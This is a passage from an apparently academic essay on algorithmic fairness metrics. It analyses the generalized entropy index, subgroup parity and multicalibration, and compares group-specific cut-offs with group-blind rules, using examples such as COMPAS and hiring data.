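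Jin, Gim and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy* that a between-group part of zero also does not mean equal error rates. Wrongful acceptances can offset wrongful rejections in a group's average benefit. C2 wrongly accepts all the undeserving people in groups 1 and 3 but only a third of those in group 2. Equalized odds guarantees a between-group part of zero only if the groups have equal base rates. Suppose a rule wrongly rejects 20 percent of deserving people and wrongly accepts 20 percent of undeserving people in each of two groups, but 60 percent of the first group are deserving and 30 percent of the second. The average benefits are then 0.96 and 1.08.

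The definition of benefit determines what the index treats as parity. C1 has statistical parity because it accepts half of each group, while C2 accepts 50, 25 and 75 percent. Speicher and colleagues match the benefit to the fairness criterion. For statistical parity, everyone accepted gets 1 and everyone rejected gets 0, regardless of what they deserve. With these benefits, the between-group part is zero for C1 and 0.1 for C2, which reverses their ranking. The total is 0.5 for any rule that accepts five of the ten people, including C1, C2 and a rule that makes no mistakes. The within-group part then reflects only the fact that some members of a group were accepted and others rejected, which is not a flaw in a rule meant to select people.

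### What the within-group part picks up

With the original benefits (0, 1 and 2), the index for yes-or-no decisions depends on just two numbers. Let $e$ be the share of people about whom the rule is wrong, and $d$ the acceptance rate minus the share who deserve a yes. The average benefit is $1+d$ and the variance is $e-d^2$, so

$$E = \frac{e-d^2}{2(1+d)^2}.$$

When a rule accepts the right number of people, $d$ is zero and the index is half the error rate. C1 is wrong about four people in ten and scores 0.2, while C2 is wrong about six in ten and scores 0.3. The same formula holds inside each group, so the within-group part largely measures how often the rule is wrong.

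That makes it different from individual fairness in the sense of Dwork and colleagues, even though *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* describes the within-group part as measuring individual fairness within each group. Suppose two applicants with identical records both get a loan, and only one repays. Their benefits are 1 and 2, so the index counts inequality even though the lender treated them identically. The index can also fail to detect when a lender favors the person with the lower score. Suppose two people in one group would both repay, but the lender accepts the one with the lower score and rejects the one with the higher score. Swapping the two decisions would restore the order but leave the index unchanged, because the index does not depend on who receives each benefit.

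It does separate good ways of reaching parity from bad ones. In the earlier example, an employer has eight jobs and twenty applicants. If each applicant represents many people with the same score, the five hiring rules give the following values (rounded to three decimals).

| Rule | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off at 60 | 0.008 | 0.180 | 0.189 |
| Parity, B's top four | 0.005 | 0.203 | 0.208 |
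| Parity, four from B by lot | 0.005 | 0.253 | 0.258 |
| Parity, B's bottom four | 0.005 | 0.302 | 0.307 |
| Parity at two and two | 0.008 | 0.310 | 0.318 |

Statistical parity does not bring the between-group part to zero here, because a larger share of A deserves a job. Moving from one cut-off to the best version of parity raises the within-group part by 0.023. A careless or hostile version that chooses B's weakest applicants instead of its strongest adds another 0.1, several times as much. Leaving four posts empty gives the highest total unfairness, because it turns away the largest number of capable people.

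### What Proposition 3.3 proves

Speicher and colleagues use the split to argue that closing gaps between groups can raise unfairness within them. Their Proposition 3.3 compares two rules chosen from the same set and subject to the same minimum accuracy. The first minimizes the total index, with ties broken in favor of the lowest between-group part. The second minimizes the between-group part. If the two rules have different between-group parts, the second has a higher within-group part and a higher total.

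If the two rules have different between-group parts, the second rule's must be lower, because it is the lowest available. The second rule's total must then be higher than the first rule's, because if the totals were equal, its lower between-group part would have won it the tie. Since the total is the sum of the two parts, the second rule must have a higher within-group part.

This argument holds for any total that is the sum of two parts, and it uses no facts about groups, errors or entropy. For example, a tenant who looks only for the lowest rent will spend more on travel than one who minimises rent and travel together, unless both pay the same rent. The proposition is true, but it is close to a restatement of what "lowest total" means.

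The proposition also uses an unusual baseline. Its first rule minimises the index, whereas the natural worry is that an organisation increases unfairness within the groups by adding a parity constraint to an ordinary classifier, trained for accuracy. Speicher and colleagues prove (Proposition 3.2) that the most accurate rule and the rule with the lowest index can differ. Adding parity to an ordinary classifier can lower the within-group part. Suppose the most accurate model available wrongly rejects three of the ten members of one group and makes no mistakes about the ten members of another. Its between-group part is 0.016 and its within-group part is 0.073. A model that instead wrongly accepts two people from each group makes one more mistake, but its between-group part is zero and its within-group part is 0.056.

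Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether parity constraints raise the within-group part in practice. In one of their experiments, on COMPAS data, Speicher and colleagues found that the within-group part rose among white defendants.

### Why the between-group part is usually small

The between-group part can't fall when one divides the groups further, for instance from race alone to race and gender (Proposition 3.4). In the ten-person example, C2 has a between-group part of zero, but splitting group 1 into its two members, who have benefits of 0 and 2, raises it to 0.1. If everyone is a group of one, the between-group part is the whole index. Its share of the total always lies between 0 and 100 percent, and both extremes occur (Proposition 3.5). The share is 100 percent if everyone in one group gets a benefit of 1 and everyone else gets 0, and it is zero if half of each group gets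 1 and the other half 0.

On real data, the between-group share of total unfairness was near the bottom of this range. Speicher and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the COMPAS data, formed groups from gender and race, and varied the cut-off for rating a defendant low-risk. The between-group part peaked near 0.01 and total unfairness near 0.6.

Comparing those two peaks exaggerates the contrast. About 55 percent of the defendants did not reoffend, so a rule that rates every defendant high-risk has an index of $0.55/(2 \times 0.45)$, or 0.61, which means the peak of 0.6 comes from a rule nobody would use. At the setting chosen for accuracy, the logistic regression had a total of 0.145. A between-group part of at most 0.01 is at most about 7 percent of that total, which is still small. The between-group share grew as Speicher and colleagues combined gender, race and age into more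 groups. It also depended on the type of model. For some groupings, a random forest had a much smaller share than the other models, with similar accuracy and a similar total.

They conclude that methods aimed only at group gaps reduce total unfairness only when the between-group part is a large share of it. This is right as accounting, but economists have argued for decades about whether a small between-group part means that the gaps between groups are a minor problem.

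In the 1970s, inequality between ethnic groups made up only about 15 percent of income inequality in Malaysia, and the economist Sudhir Anand recommended that the government concentrate on inequality within ethnic groups. The between-group part for race or gender is typically below 15 percent of the total, according to Kanbur (2003) in *The Policy Significance of Inequality Decompositions*. Lanjouw and Rao (2011), in *Revisiting Between-Group Inequality Measurement*, also observe that standard methods rarely find much inequality between groups.

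Part of the explanation is that the share compares the between-group part with total inequality. It could reach 100 percent only if every household formed its own group or all members of each group had the same income. *Reinterpreting between-group inequality* (Elbers, Lanjouw and colleagues, 2007) therefore proposes a second measure, which divides the actual between-group part by the largest one possible with the same incomes, group sizes and order of groups from poorest to richest. This maximum is found by assigning the lowest incomes to the poorest group, the next lowest to the next group, and so on.

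| Groups compared | Share of total inequality | Share of the largest possible between-group part |
|---|---|---|
| United States, five racial groups | 8.4% | 14.7% |
| South Africa, four racial groups | 33.3% | 56.4% |
| South Africa, African and non-African | 28.5% | 49.9% |
| South Africa, white and non-white | 27.1% | 79.6% |

The two ways of dividing South Africans into two groups look equally important by the usual share. The division between white people and everyone else looks more important by the second measure, because the two groups' spending barely overlaps. Elbers and colleagues offer their measure as a complement to the usual share. It makes much less difference for the United States.

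For C1 in the ten-person example, the largest possible between-group part is 0.1, so measuring against this maximum instead of total inequality raises the share from 12.5 to 25 percent. The shares are smaller in a real case. According to figures from the news organisation ProPublica, quoted on the blog mathbabe (2016), COMPAS wrongly rated 45 percent of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher-risk, against 23 percent of white ones. If a correct rating counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and we assume for simplicity that the two groups are equally large, this gap makes up about 5 percent of total inequality among people who did not reoffend. Measuring against the maximum raises this to only about 10 percent.

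Yet few people would call this gap of 22 percentage points small. The index makes it look small partly because it squares differences. With the same number of wrong ratings overall, the largest possible gap would be 68 points. The actual gap is about a third of that, which becomes roughly a tenth when squared.

The other reason is noise. *Re-Interpreting Sub-Group Inequality Decompositions*, an earlier working paper by Elbers, Lanjouw and colleagues (2005), describes an imaginary country of poor serfs and rich landlords. At first all serfs have one income and all landlords another, so all inequality is between the groups. Then luck makes some serfs a little richer and some a little poorer, and likewise for landlords. The group averages haven't changed, and the luckiest serf is still far poorer than the poorest landlord, but the between-group share of inequality has fallen. Prediction errors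 can have the same effect in an algorithm. If a risk model becomes less accurate at random, in a way that leaves each group's average benefit unchanged, the gap between groups becomes a smaller share of a larger total, but it would be strange to call the gap less serious.

The between-group part also depends on group size. Speicher and colleagues give an example in which group A makes up 70 percent of the people who deserve a negative decision and group B 30 percent. If the false positive rate is 80 percent in A and 60 percent in B, and avoiding a false positive counts as the benefit, the between-group part is 0.06. If the rates are swapped, it is 0.04. They present this sensitivity to size as an improvement on measures based only on the difference in rates. But it also means that the same 20-point gap adds less to measured unfairness when the minority has the higher false positive rate.

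Kanbur argues that a small between-group share would not settle priorities, even if inequality were measured perfectly. People's identity comes partly from the groups they belong to, and many hold that a difference due only to race or gender is unacceptable however little it adds to total inequality. The share also leaves out the cost of reducing inequality. A government should compare how much each policy reduces inequality per dollar, which can't be worked out from the sizes of the two parts.

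This last point carries over well to algorithms. An organisation can often narrow a gap in error rates with little effort by changing the cut-offs. Most of the within-group part comes from wrong predictions, and reducing it takes better data or a better model, if the outcome is predictable at all. Kanbur also argues that members of a group may share resources that household surveys miss, such as safety or local services, so the surveys overstate inequality within groups. This argument carries over less well, because a defendant whom a court wrongly detains cannot share in the correct decisions that other defendants received.

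So the COMPAS figures are no reason to treat the group gap as minor. Nor are they a reason to read the remaining 93 percent or more as mistreatment within groups, since even a model that ranked everyone as well as the data allowed would leave a large within-group part.

### Chosen benefits and the pull towards accepting everyone

Speicher and colleagues acknowledge that the values 0, 1 and 2 are a choice, and they expect the right values to vary with the context. Jin and colleagues generalise them to $c-a$, $c$ and $c+a$. A high ratio of $c$ to $a$ brings the index measured on a sample closer to its true value, but Jin and colleagues warn that it can also make the index so small that unfairness becomes hard to detect.

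Adding the same amount to everyone's benefit can even change which of two rules counts as fairer. Suppose 55 percent of people deserve a yes. One rule is wrong about 34 percent of people, half of them wrongly accepted and half wrongly rejected. Another rule rejects everybody. With benefits of 0, 1 and 2, the first rule has an index of 0.17 and the second 0.61. Adding 4 to each benefit changes the figures to 0.0068 and 0.0062, so rejecting everybody comes out slightly fairer. The three outcomes are still in the same order and equally spaced, and it is hard to think of a moral argument for adding any particular amount.

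With the original values, the index tends to be lower for lenient rules. The benefits from a wrongful acceptance and a wrongful rejection are equally far from 1, but the index divides by the average benefit, which wrongful acceptances raise and wrongful rejections lower. In Example A.1, Speicher and colleagues consider people who look identical in the available data, of whom a share $p$, less than half, should be accepted. Rejecting them all is the most accurate rule, correct for $1-p$ of them, but accepting them all gives the lowest index despite being correct for only $p$. If $p$ is 10 percent, the index is 0.012 for accepting everyone and 0.056 for rejecting everyone.

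This can happen even when people are distinguishable. In the example with C1 and C2, accepting all ten people gives an index of 0.056, far below that of either classifier, even though half the decisions are wrong. On the COMPAS data, rating every defendant low-risk would be right about 55 percent of the time and have an index of about 0.06, while the trained logistic regression was right 66 percent of the time and had an index of 0.145. Judged by the index alone, it would be better to discard the model and release everyone. Some people would support that, but it depends on how harmful detention is compared with crime, and scoring outcomes as 0, 1 or 2 builds a judgment about that into the index. The problem is less acute where places are limited, because an employer with eight jobs, for example, can't accept everyone.

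Hoda Heidari and Krishna Gummadi, two of the researchers behind the index, soon raised the further difficulty that an inequality index can favour levelling down. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) compares a model that gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each with one that gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. The first has an index of zero and the second 0.016, so the first counts as fairer, although the second leaves four people clearly better off and the fifth only slightly worse off. The paper proposes measuring welfare instead, by raising each benefit to a power between 0 and 1 and taking the average. With square roots, the second model scores higher, at 1.00 compared with 0.89.

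The change does not address leniency. A wrongful acceptance still carries the highest benefit, so accepting everyone does even better on welfare than on inequality. However, Heidari and colleagues set a minimum level of welfare instead of maximising it, and then look for the model with the smallest prediction loss that reaches that level. The designer has to decide how high the minimum should be.

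## Smaller subgroups hidden by parity between large groups

A rule can accept Black and white people at the same rate, and men and women at the same rate, while rejecting every Black woman. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which half the population is Black and half is white, each race is half male and half female, and the rule accepts only Black men and white women.

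| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Statistical parity holds by race and by sex. If half of each subgroup deserves a yes, equalized odds holds too, because the true and false positive rates are also 50 percent for each race and each sex. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to favor one party. In Dwork and colleagues' example of subset targeting, an advertiser hid its treatment of a subgroup on purpose. Gerrymandering can also happen by accident, since an algorithm that has to equalize rates only by race and by sex may produce any rule that does so.

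The natural remedy is to require parity for subgroups too, but the requirement can't cover every possible set of people, because one such set is everyone the rule got wrong, and any imperfect rule would fail a test that included it. Kearns and colleagues therefore test only subgroups that a fairly simple formula can pick out from protected attributes such as race, sex and age. Wu and colleagues object that it is unclear where to stop dividing groups. A survey with 6 religions, 7 races, 20 countries of origin and 3 sexual orientations has 2,520 combinations.

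### Weighting each gap by the subgroup's size

For statistical parity, the requirement is that every subgroup $g$ on the list satisfies

$$P(g)\,\big|P(D=1 \mid g) - P(D=1)\big| \le \gamma.$$

A subgroup's weighted gap is its share of the population multiplied by the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. In the example, each race and each sex has a weighted gap of zero, while each of the four subgroups has a weighted gap of 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125. The version for false positive rates compares those rates instead, and weights the gap by the share of the population that belongs to the subgroup and has a negative true outcome.

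The weighting makes the gaps easier to estimate. A dataset may contain only a handful of people from a small subgroup, which makes the estimate of their acceptance rate unreliable, but their weighted gap is small whatever the rate is. With $d$ yes-or-no attributes there are $2^d$ full combinations, but data on roughly $d/\varepsilon^2$ people is enough to estimate all their weighted gaps to within $\varepsilon$.

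The drawback is that very small subgroups have almost no protection. Suppose a lender accepts a quarter of all applicants and $\gamma$ is 0.005. The acceptance rate of a subgroup that makes up 20 percent of applicants can then differ from the overall rate by at most 2.5 percentage points, but the lender may reject every member of a subgroup that makes up 2 percent, or 20,000 people among a million applicants.

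Permitted gaps can also add up. If Black men and Black women both fall short by the full $\gamma$, Black people as a whole fall short by $2\gamma$, so the list of subgroups should include the large groups. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) monitors both subgroups and large groups because, when some subgroups are very sparse, fair treatment of most subgroups does not guarantee parity between the large groups.

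### The learner and the auditor

To train a classifier that meets the requirement, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two programs. The learner tries to predict accurately, and the auditor looks for subgroups with large gaps. The version they ran measures gaps in false positive rates.

1. The learner trains a classifier for accuracy alone.
2. The auditor searches for the subgroup with the largest weighted gap, judged on the average of all the classifiers trained so far.
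3. If that gap is above $\gamma$, the auditor adds a penalty for it. When the subgroup has too many false positives, the penalty makes it costlier for the learner to give a positive prediction to members whose true outcome is negative. When it has too few, such predictions become cheaper.
4. The learner trains a new classifier, using the average of all the penalties so far.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for thousands of rounds. The result is a random mixture of all the classifiers, each with equal weight.

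If both programs always solved their parts perfectly, this process would converge on the most accurate mixture that meets the requirement. Kearns and colleagues also designed a slower variant and proved that, under the same assumption, it gets close to that mixture in a reasonable number of rounds.

The condition is strong because auditing is hard. Finding a badly treated subgroup amounts to predicting the decisions from protected attributes alone. In the race-and-sex example, guessing from race or from sex is right only half the time. Guessing "yes" for Black men and "no" for everybody else is right 75 percent of the time, which reveals that Black men are a subgroup with a gap. An efficient auditor could therefore also efficiently find a rule that predicts better than chance when no available rule fits the data perfectly, a problem computer scientists call agnostic learning. Under standard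 assumptions, no algorithm can solve this problem in a reasonable time on all data, even when the rules are simple combinations of attributes or weighted sums with a cut-off.

This result concerns the worst case. Ordinary learning methods often do well on real data at tasks that are hard in theory, and any of them can serve as an auditor. But even if such an auditor finds no gap, one may still exist.

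### How much accuracy subgroup parity cost

Kearns and colleagues tried the procedure on records of 1,994 US communities, predicting which were in the top 30 percent for violent crime. They treated 18 attributes, mostly about race, as protected. The subgroups are sets of communities, not people, defined by weighted sums of these attributes. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) criticises such subgroups as much harder to interpret than combinations like "Black women over 50".

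Always predicting low crime would be wrong 30 percent of the time. The classifiers ranged from about 12 percent error with a largest weighted gap of 0.025 to about 21 percent error with no gap. The compromises in between added much less error. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018), the same researchers reduced the largest gap from 0.026 to below 0.005 while the error rose from 12 to 16 percent. For a subgroup whose low-crime communities make up a tenth of all communities, this means the difference in false positive rates shrinks from 26 percentage points to less than 5.

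They also tested whether their auditor was missing anything. With only two protected attributes, the white and Black shares of the population, they could check 400 subgroups one by one. At the start, 61 percent had a weighted gap above 0.02, but after 1,301 rounds none had a gap above 0.0028.

### Whether closing large gaps widens smaller ones

Closing gaps between large groups can also close the gaps between their subgroups. It doesn't in the gerrymandering example, but that example depends on an unusual pattern in which being a woman helps white applicants and hurts Black ones. Suppose instead that being Black lowers the acceptance rate by the same amount for men and women, being a woman lowers it by the same amount for both races, and the sexes are equally common in each race. Closing the gaps between the races and between the sexes then closes every gap between the four subgroups.

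In their 2018 study, Kearns and colleagues used real data to train one set of classifiers to equalise false positive rates for each protected attribute separately and another set with the learner and auditor. They then audited both sets for subgroup gaps.

| Data | Did parity by single attributes also narrow subgroup gaps? | Compared with training for subgroup parity |
|---|---|---|
| Communities and crime | Yes | Clearly worse |
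| Law school | Yes | Almost as good |
| Adult income | Yes | Clearly worse |
| Student performance | No consistent effect | Clearly worse |

Gerrymandering did occur, in the sense that parity by single attributes usually left sizeable subgroup gaps. But these gaps were mostly left over from the unconstrained classifier, and the parity constraint tended to shrink them. On the student data, the learner and auditor eliminated the largest gap while adding about 2 percentage points of error. Parity by single attributes never got that gap below 0.002 and added over 3 points of error. The experiments used small datasets, of 396 to 2,053 records, and simple linear classifiers.

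More recent work confirms that looking at one attribute at a time can be misleading. *Intersectional Divergence* (2025) examined prediction errors in data on law students, incomes and criminal defendants, and found a model that seemed to have only a small bias by race but had a much larger one that depended on sex. *Failing on Bias Mitigation* (2026) found in government data that one racial category had very low error gaps on its own, but combining race with religion revealed discrimination. Neither paper compares subgroup gaps before and after closing the gaps between larger groups, so neither counts against the 2018 finding.

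There is better evidence that helping one large group can harm another. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2023) found that methods aimed at one attribute, such as sex, can make a model less fair by another, such as race. This happened less when the two attributes were more positively correlated, which makes sense because helping the disadvantaged sex also helps the disadvantaged race if the two groups overlap heavily. The side effect also depends on the method. In *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025), it was at most 5 percent for five methods and larger for Fair-SMOTE and FairGenerate.

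### Multicalibration

Calibration has the same weakness as parity. Suppose a model gives everyone in the race-and-sex example a score of 50 percent, but the actual success rate would be 70 percent for Black men and for white women, and 30 percent for Black women and for white men. Half of each race and half of each sex succeed, so the score is calibrated by race and by sex, but it is 20 points off for every subgroup.

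In *Multicalibration* (2018), Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues independently proposed a remedy similar to that of Kearns and colleagues. Multicalibration requires scores to be approximately calibrated in every subgroup that a chosen class of formulas can pick out, including overlapping subgroups.

One can reach it by correcting any model repeatedly. Each correction takes a subgroup and a score at which the average outcome differs noticeably from the score, and shifts the score for those people by the difference. If these people make up a share $m$ of the population and their score was off by $\delta$, the correction lowers the model's mean squared error by $m\delta^2$. This error can't fall below zero, so the corrections must end if one ignores tiny subgroups and tiny differences. In the example, Black men are a quarter of the population and their score is off by 0.2, so correcting it lowers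 the error by 0.01.

Each correction therefore makes the scores more accurate on the data used, whereas requiring equal false positive rates usually reduces accuracy. Finding a miscalibrated subgroup is hard in the worst case, for the same reason that the auditor's search is hard. Multicalibration also doesn't equalise acceptance or error rates. The conflict Kleinberg and colleagues proved between calibration and equal average scores also applies to subgroups.

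Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) report in *MCGrad* that industry has made little use of multicalibration. They say this is because existing methods require users to list the subgroups in advance, don't scale, or worsen other measures of performance. Their method, developed at Meta, needs no such list and often improves those other measures.

### People in the same subgroup

Subgroup parity is still a requirement on averages, so an employer can meet it while hiring a subgroup's weakest applicants. Smaller subgroups would help only if the attributes that define them were related to applicants' qualifications, and protected attributes are a poor choice for that.

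The smallest possible subgroup is a single person. Kearns and colleagues connect this case to a definition by Joseph and others, under which a decision-maker must never favor a less qualified person over a more qualified one. Meeting that definition requires assumptions about how qualifications depend on the available data, and subgroup parity was designed to avoid such assumptions.

The learner and auditor produce a mixture of classifiers. If the decision-maker draws a new one at random for each applicant, two people with identical records may get different decisions. Drawing a single classifier for everyone avoids this, but the guarantee covers only the average of the mixture, so the classifier drawn may have large subgroup gaps.

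Multicalibration doesn't require scores to rank people within a subgroup either. With four subgroups that don't overlap, giving all members their subgroup's success rate as a score satisfies it perfectly. An employer who wanted to hire some Black women but not all would then have no basis in the scores for choosing among them.

### Gaps on new data

Kearns and colleagues measured their gaps on the same data they used for training. Whether a guarantee holds for new people depends largely on how many members of each subgroup are in the training data.

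*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) divided the Adult income data by race, sex, age and country of birth (US or not), and trained on 4,522 people. This gave 228 overlapping subgroups with an average of 20 people each, of whom about 5 had a high income. If the true positive rate in a subgroup is 60 percent, an estimate from 5 high earners has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. Estimating the rate to within 5 points with 95 percent confidence would take roughly 370 high earners from that subgroup.

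The study then took classifiers trained without any parity constraint, tested them on people outside the training data, and counted the gaps in true positive rates that were too large to attribute to chance.

| Data | Subgroups tested | Gaps too large to be luck |
|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 221 | 61 |
| COMPAS | 35 | 27 |
| German credit | 31 | fewer than 1 on average |

The German credit data contained almost no demonstrable unfairness, and the apparent gaps were mostly noise. At high strength, a training penalty that pushed against every apparent gap raised the log loss, a measure of prediction error, from about 0.53 to 0.69. Because 70 percent of the applicants were good risks, giving each of them a 70 percent chance, without using any information about them individually, would have produced a lower log loss of 0.61.

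As a remedy, the study proposes penalising mainly the part of a gap that sampling noise can't explain. At the same strength, this penalty left the log loss on the German data at about 0.53. On the Adult data, it roughly halved the average unexplained gap among new people, from 0.020 to 0.010. A penalty on all gaps achieved about the same reduction, but with a log loss of 0.41 instead of 0.38. So gains in subgroup parity can carry over to new data, at least on average.

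They carry over least reliably for the smallest subgroups. *MIFair* (2026), which presents another method for subgroup parity, reports weaker results where data were scarce, particularly for non-white people, although the remaining gaps were within the chosen tolerance. The method in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* waits for statistical proof, so it does little to close a real gap in a small subgroup if that gap never reaches significance, as may happen. Like weighting by size, it gives less protection to subgroups with fewer members in the data.

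## How a parity rule chooses people: group cut-offs, group-blind rules and lotteries

Parity fixes a rate for each group, and the decision rule determines which people make up that rate. A rule that uses group membership can satisfy statistical parity and still accept the strongest members of every group, whereas a group-blind rule generally has to change how people rank within their groups to satisfy it. Some combinations of fairness criteria lead to decisions by lottery.

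### Separate cut-offs for each group

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, worked out the best rule for deciding which defendants a court should detain before trial. Let $p$ be the chance that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and let $c$ be the cost of detaining one person, measured in crimes. $D=1$ now means detention, so a "yes" is bad for the person. Detaining someone is worth $p-c$ on average, and the value of a whole rule is

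$$u = E\big[D\,(p-c)\big].$$

Without a parity requirement, the best rule detains everyone whose risk is at least $c$. Under statistical parity, the best rule is still a cut-off on risk, but each group has its own. The same is true for equal false positive rates, though the cut-offs differ from those under statistical parity. The theorem assumes finely graded risk estimates with no ties. The result also holds if parity is only approximate or if the court can detain only a fixed number of people.

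The proof for statistical parity is short. Suppose a rule detains one member of a group and releases a more dangerous one. Swapping the two prevents more crime without changing the group's detention rate, so the original rule wasn't the best one.

With equal false positive rates, a one-for-one swap no longer works, because it changes the number of people the court detains needlessly. A defendant with a 20 percent risk has an 80 percent chance of being harmless, and one with a 60 percent risk has a 40 percent chance. The court can therefore release one 20 percent defendant and detain two 60 percent defendants, and the expected number of needless detentions stays at 0.8. The expected number of crimes prevented rises from 0.2 to 1.2, which justifies the extra detention because one detention does less harm than one crime.

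Lipton and colleagues extended the result to rules that allow a limited gap between acceptance rates. To narrow the gap with the least loss of accuracy, an employer starts from its most accurate decisions, then accepts the highest-scoring rejected members of the disadvantaged group and rejects the lowest-scoring accepted members of the other group. Within each group, higher scorers are still accepted before lower scorers, a property they call rational ordering. The employer can also rule out any loss for the disadvantaged group by never raising that group's cut-off.

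Keeping the order within each group therefore conflicts with neither statistical parity nor accuracy in yes-or-no decisions, just as in the numerical predictions discussed earlier. This assumes that the scores rank people correctly, and Lipton and colleagues warn that unrepresentative data can make the theoretical gains hard to obtain.

The harms of separate cut-offs fall on people near them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated these harms for 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, assuming the court detains 30 percent of them. With a single cut-off, the court would detain 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white ones. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of white ones.

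| Requirement | Detainees whom a single cut-off would release | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Under statistical parity, the 17 percent are white defendants just below the single cut-off, whom the court detains in place of Black defendants just above it. As in the hiring example, their complaint rests on a comparison with the other group, because the court detains no white defendant while releasing a more dangerous white one.

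The requirement in the last row applies parity separately to people with no convictions, one or two, three or four, and five or more, so the best rule needs a cut-off for each combination of race and record. Suppose the cut-off for Black defendants is 25 percent for those with no convictions and 35 percent for those with five or more. The court then detains a Black defendant who has no convictions and a 30 percent risk, and releases one who has five convictions and a 33 percent risk. Of the three requirements, this one reduces public safety the least, but it is the only one whose best rule can detain the lower-risk of two people in the same group while releasing the higher-risk one.

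### Matching scores by rank

Many organizations need a number, such as a salary or an insurance price, rather than a yes or no. Statistical parity then requires every group to have the same distribution of scores. Xu and Strohmer's correction, described earlier, achieves this for two equally large groups by averaging their scores at each percentile. In the general version, each person receives the average of all groups' scores at that person's percentile within their own group, weighted by the groups' shares of the population. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* that this method gives the smallest mean squared error of any scores that satisfy parity.

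If a woman at the 70th percentile of women scores 50 and a man at the 70th percentile of men scores 70, both get an adjusted score of 60 when the groups are equally large. If women are 20 percent of the population, both get $0.2 \times 50 + 0.8 \times 70 = 66$. The woman's score then rises by 16 points and the man's falls by 4, so each member of the smaller group faces a larger change.

The order inside each group stays the same, because a higher rank always brings a higher average, though the distances between people can change.

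Chzhen and colleagues apply the formula to salaries and point out that when the minority's salaries are lower, paying both members of a matched pair the corrected salary costs more than before. In the example with 20 percent women, the pair's total rises from 120 to 132. The total payroll stays the same because there are four men for every woman, and the four men's losses of 4 each offset the woman's gain of 16.

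The theorem again assumes that no two people have the same score. Real scores often have ties, and the practical version of the method breaks them by adding a tiny random number to each score. This can change a person's corrected score by much more than the random number itself. Suppose a fifth of the women share a score of 50 and occupy the 40th to 60th percentiles, where men's scores run from 60 to 70. If the groups are the same size, these women's corrected scores run from 55 to 60, and each woman's place in that range is random. Giving them all the same corrected score would avoid this, but the men's and women's distributions would no longer match exactly.

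An organization that thinks full parity gives up too much can correct only part of the gap between groups. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* derives the best partial correction for two groups when the remaining distance between them is limited, using three measures of that distance. If the limit applies to the average gap across ranks, every gap shrinks by the same number of points, and gaps smaller than that disappear. If it applies to the root mean square gap, every gap shrinks by the same proportion. If it applies to the largest gap, only the gaps above the limit shrink.

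Suppose the gaps between two groups are 6, 12 and 30 points at low, middle and high ranks, and each rank holds a third of each group. Halving the distance has these effects:

| Measure to halve | Gap at low ranks | Gap at middle ranks | Gap at high ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| Average gap | 0 | 3 | 21 |
| Root mean square gap | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| Largest gap | 6 | 12 | 15 |

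All three corrections keep the order inside each group, but the choice of measure determines which members of the disadvantaged group benefit. Limiting the average gap puts the group's low-ranked members level with their counterparts, while limiting the largest gap does not help them.

### Group-blind rules and the cost of proxies

Organizations often can't use group membership when making decisions, because the law forbids it or they don't have the information. A common response is to use membership when training the rule but not when applying it. Such a rule has to rely on proxies for group membership to bring the groups' acceptance rates closer together.

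In the hiring simulation by Lipton and colleagues described earlier, the group-blind rule used hair length as a proxy for gender. It brought women's hiring rate to 105 percent of men's, but several of the short-haired women who lost out had more than 12 years of experience. Some long-haired men were hired despite having too little experience to get the job otherwise. Separate cut-offs for women and men would have selected the most experienced candidates in each group.

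Few employers would use hair length in a hiring model, so Lipton and colleagues repeated the test with real applications to a master's program in computer science at a large US university. They had about 9,000 applicants from 11 years and kept half for testing. The university had admitted men and women at nearly the same rate, so they introduced a bias by changing a quarter of the women's admissions in the data to rejections. They then trained two models on the biased data, one with a parity constraint and one without. Neither model used sex as an input.

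The other information revealed little about sex, and a model using it to tell a randomly chosen woman from a randomly chosen man would have been correct about 59 percent of the time. Even so, the constrained model tended to admit people whose country of origin, interests and other details resembled those of female applicants, and to reject people who resembled male applicants. Of the 43 people it switched from admission to rejection, five were women, all with records that looked typical of men.

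Five women out of thousands of applicants is a small number, and the bias was artificial. But the test shows that the mechanism works with ordinary admissions data and weak proxies, and that a measure meant to help women can lead to the rejection of women who would have been admitted without it.

At the same accuracy, separate cut-offs did only slightly better than the blind model, raising women's admission rate to 78.3 percent of men's, compared with 77.6 percent. The blind method could go no higher, but separate cut-offs could reach about 100 percent while losing less than 1 percent in accuracy. The differences were larger in some public datasets. In income data, the blind method left women's rate of high-income predictions at 29 percent of men's, slightly lower than with no constraint, while separate cut-offs of equal accuracy raised it to 53 percent. These further comparisons measured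 accuracy and acceptance rates, but not who lost out within each group.

All of these experiments used the same training method, which its designers built as an approximation. A better method might in principle avoid the harm.

### The best possible group-blind rule

Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, proved that a better group-blind method can't generally avoid reordering people within groups. Suppose the best blind prediction without a parity constraint has different distributions in two groups, and no one's features determine which group they belong to. Then any group-blind score with the same distribution in both groups must change that prediction's ranking of people within the groups.

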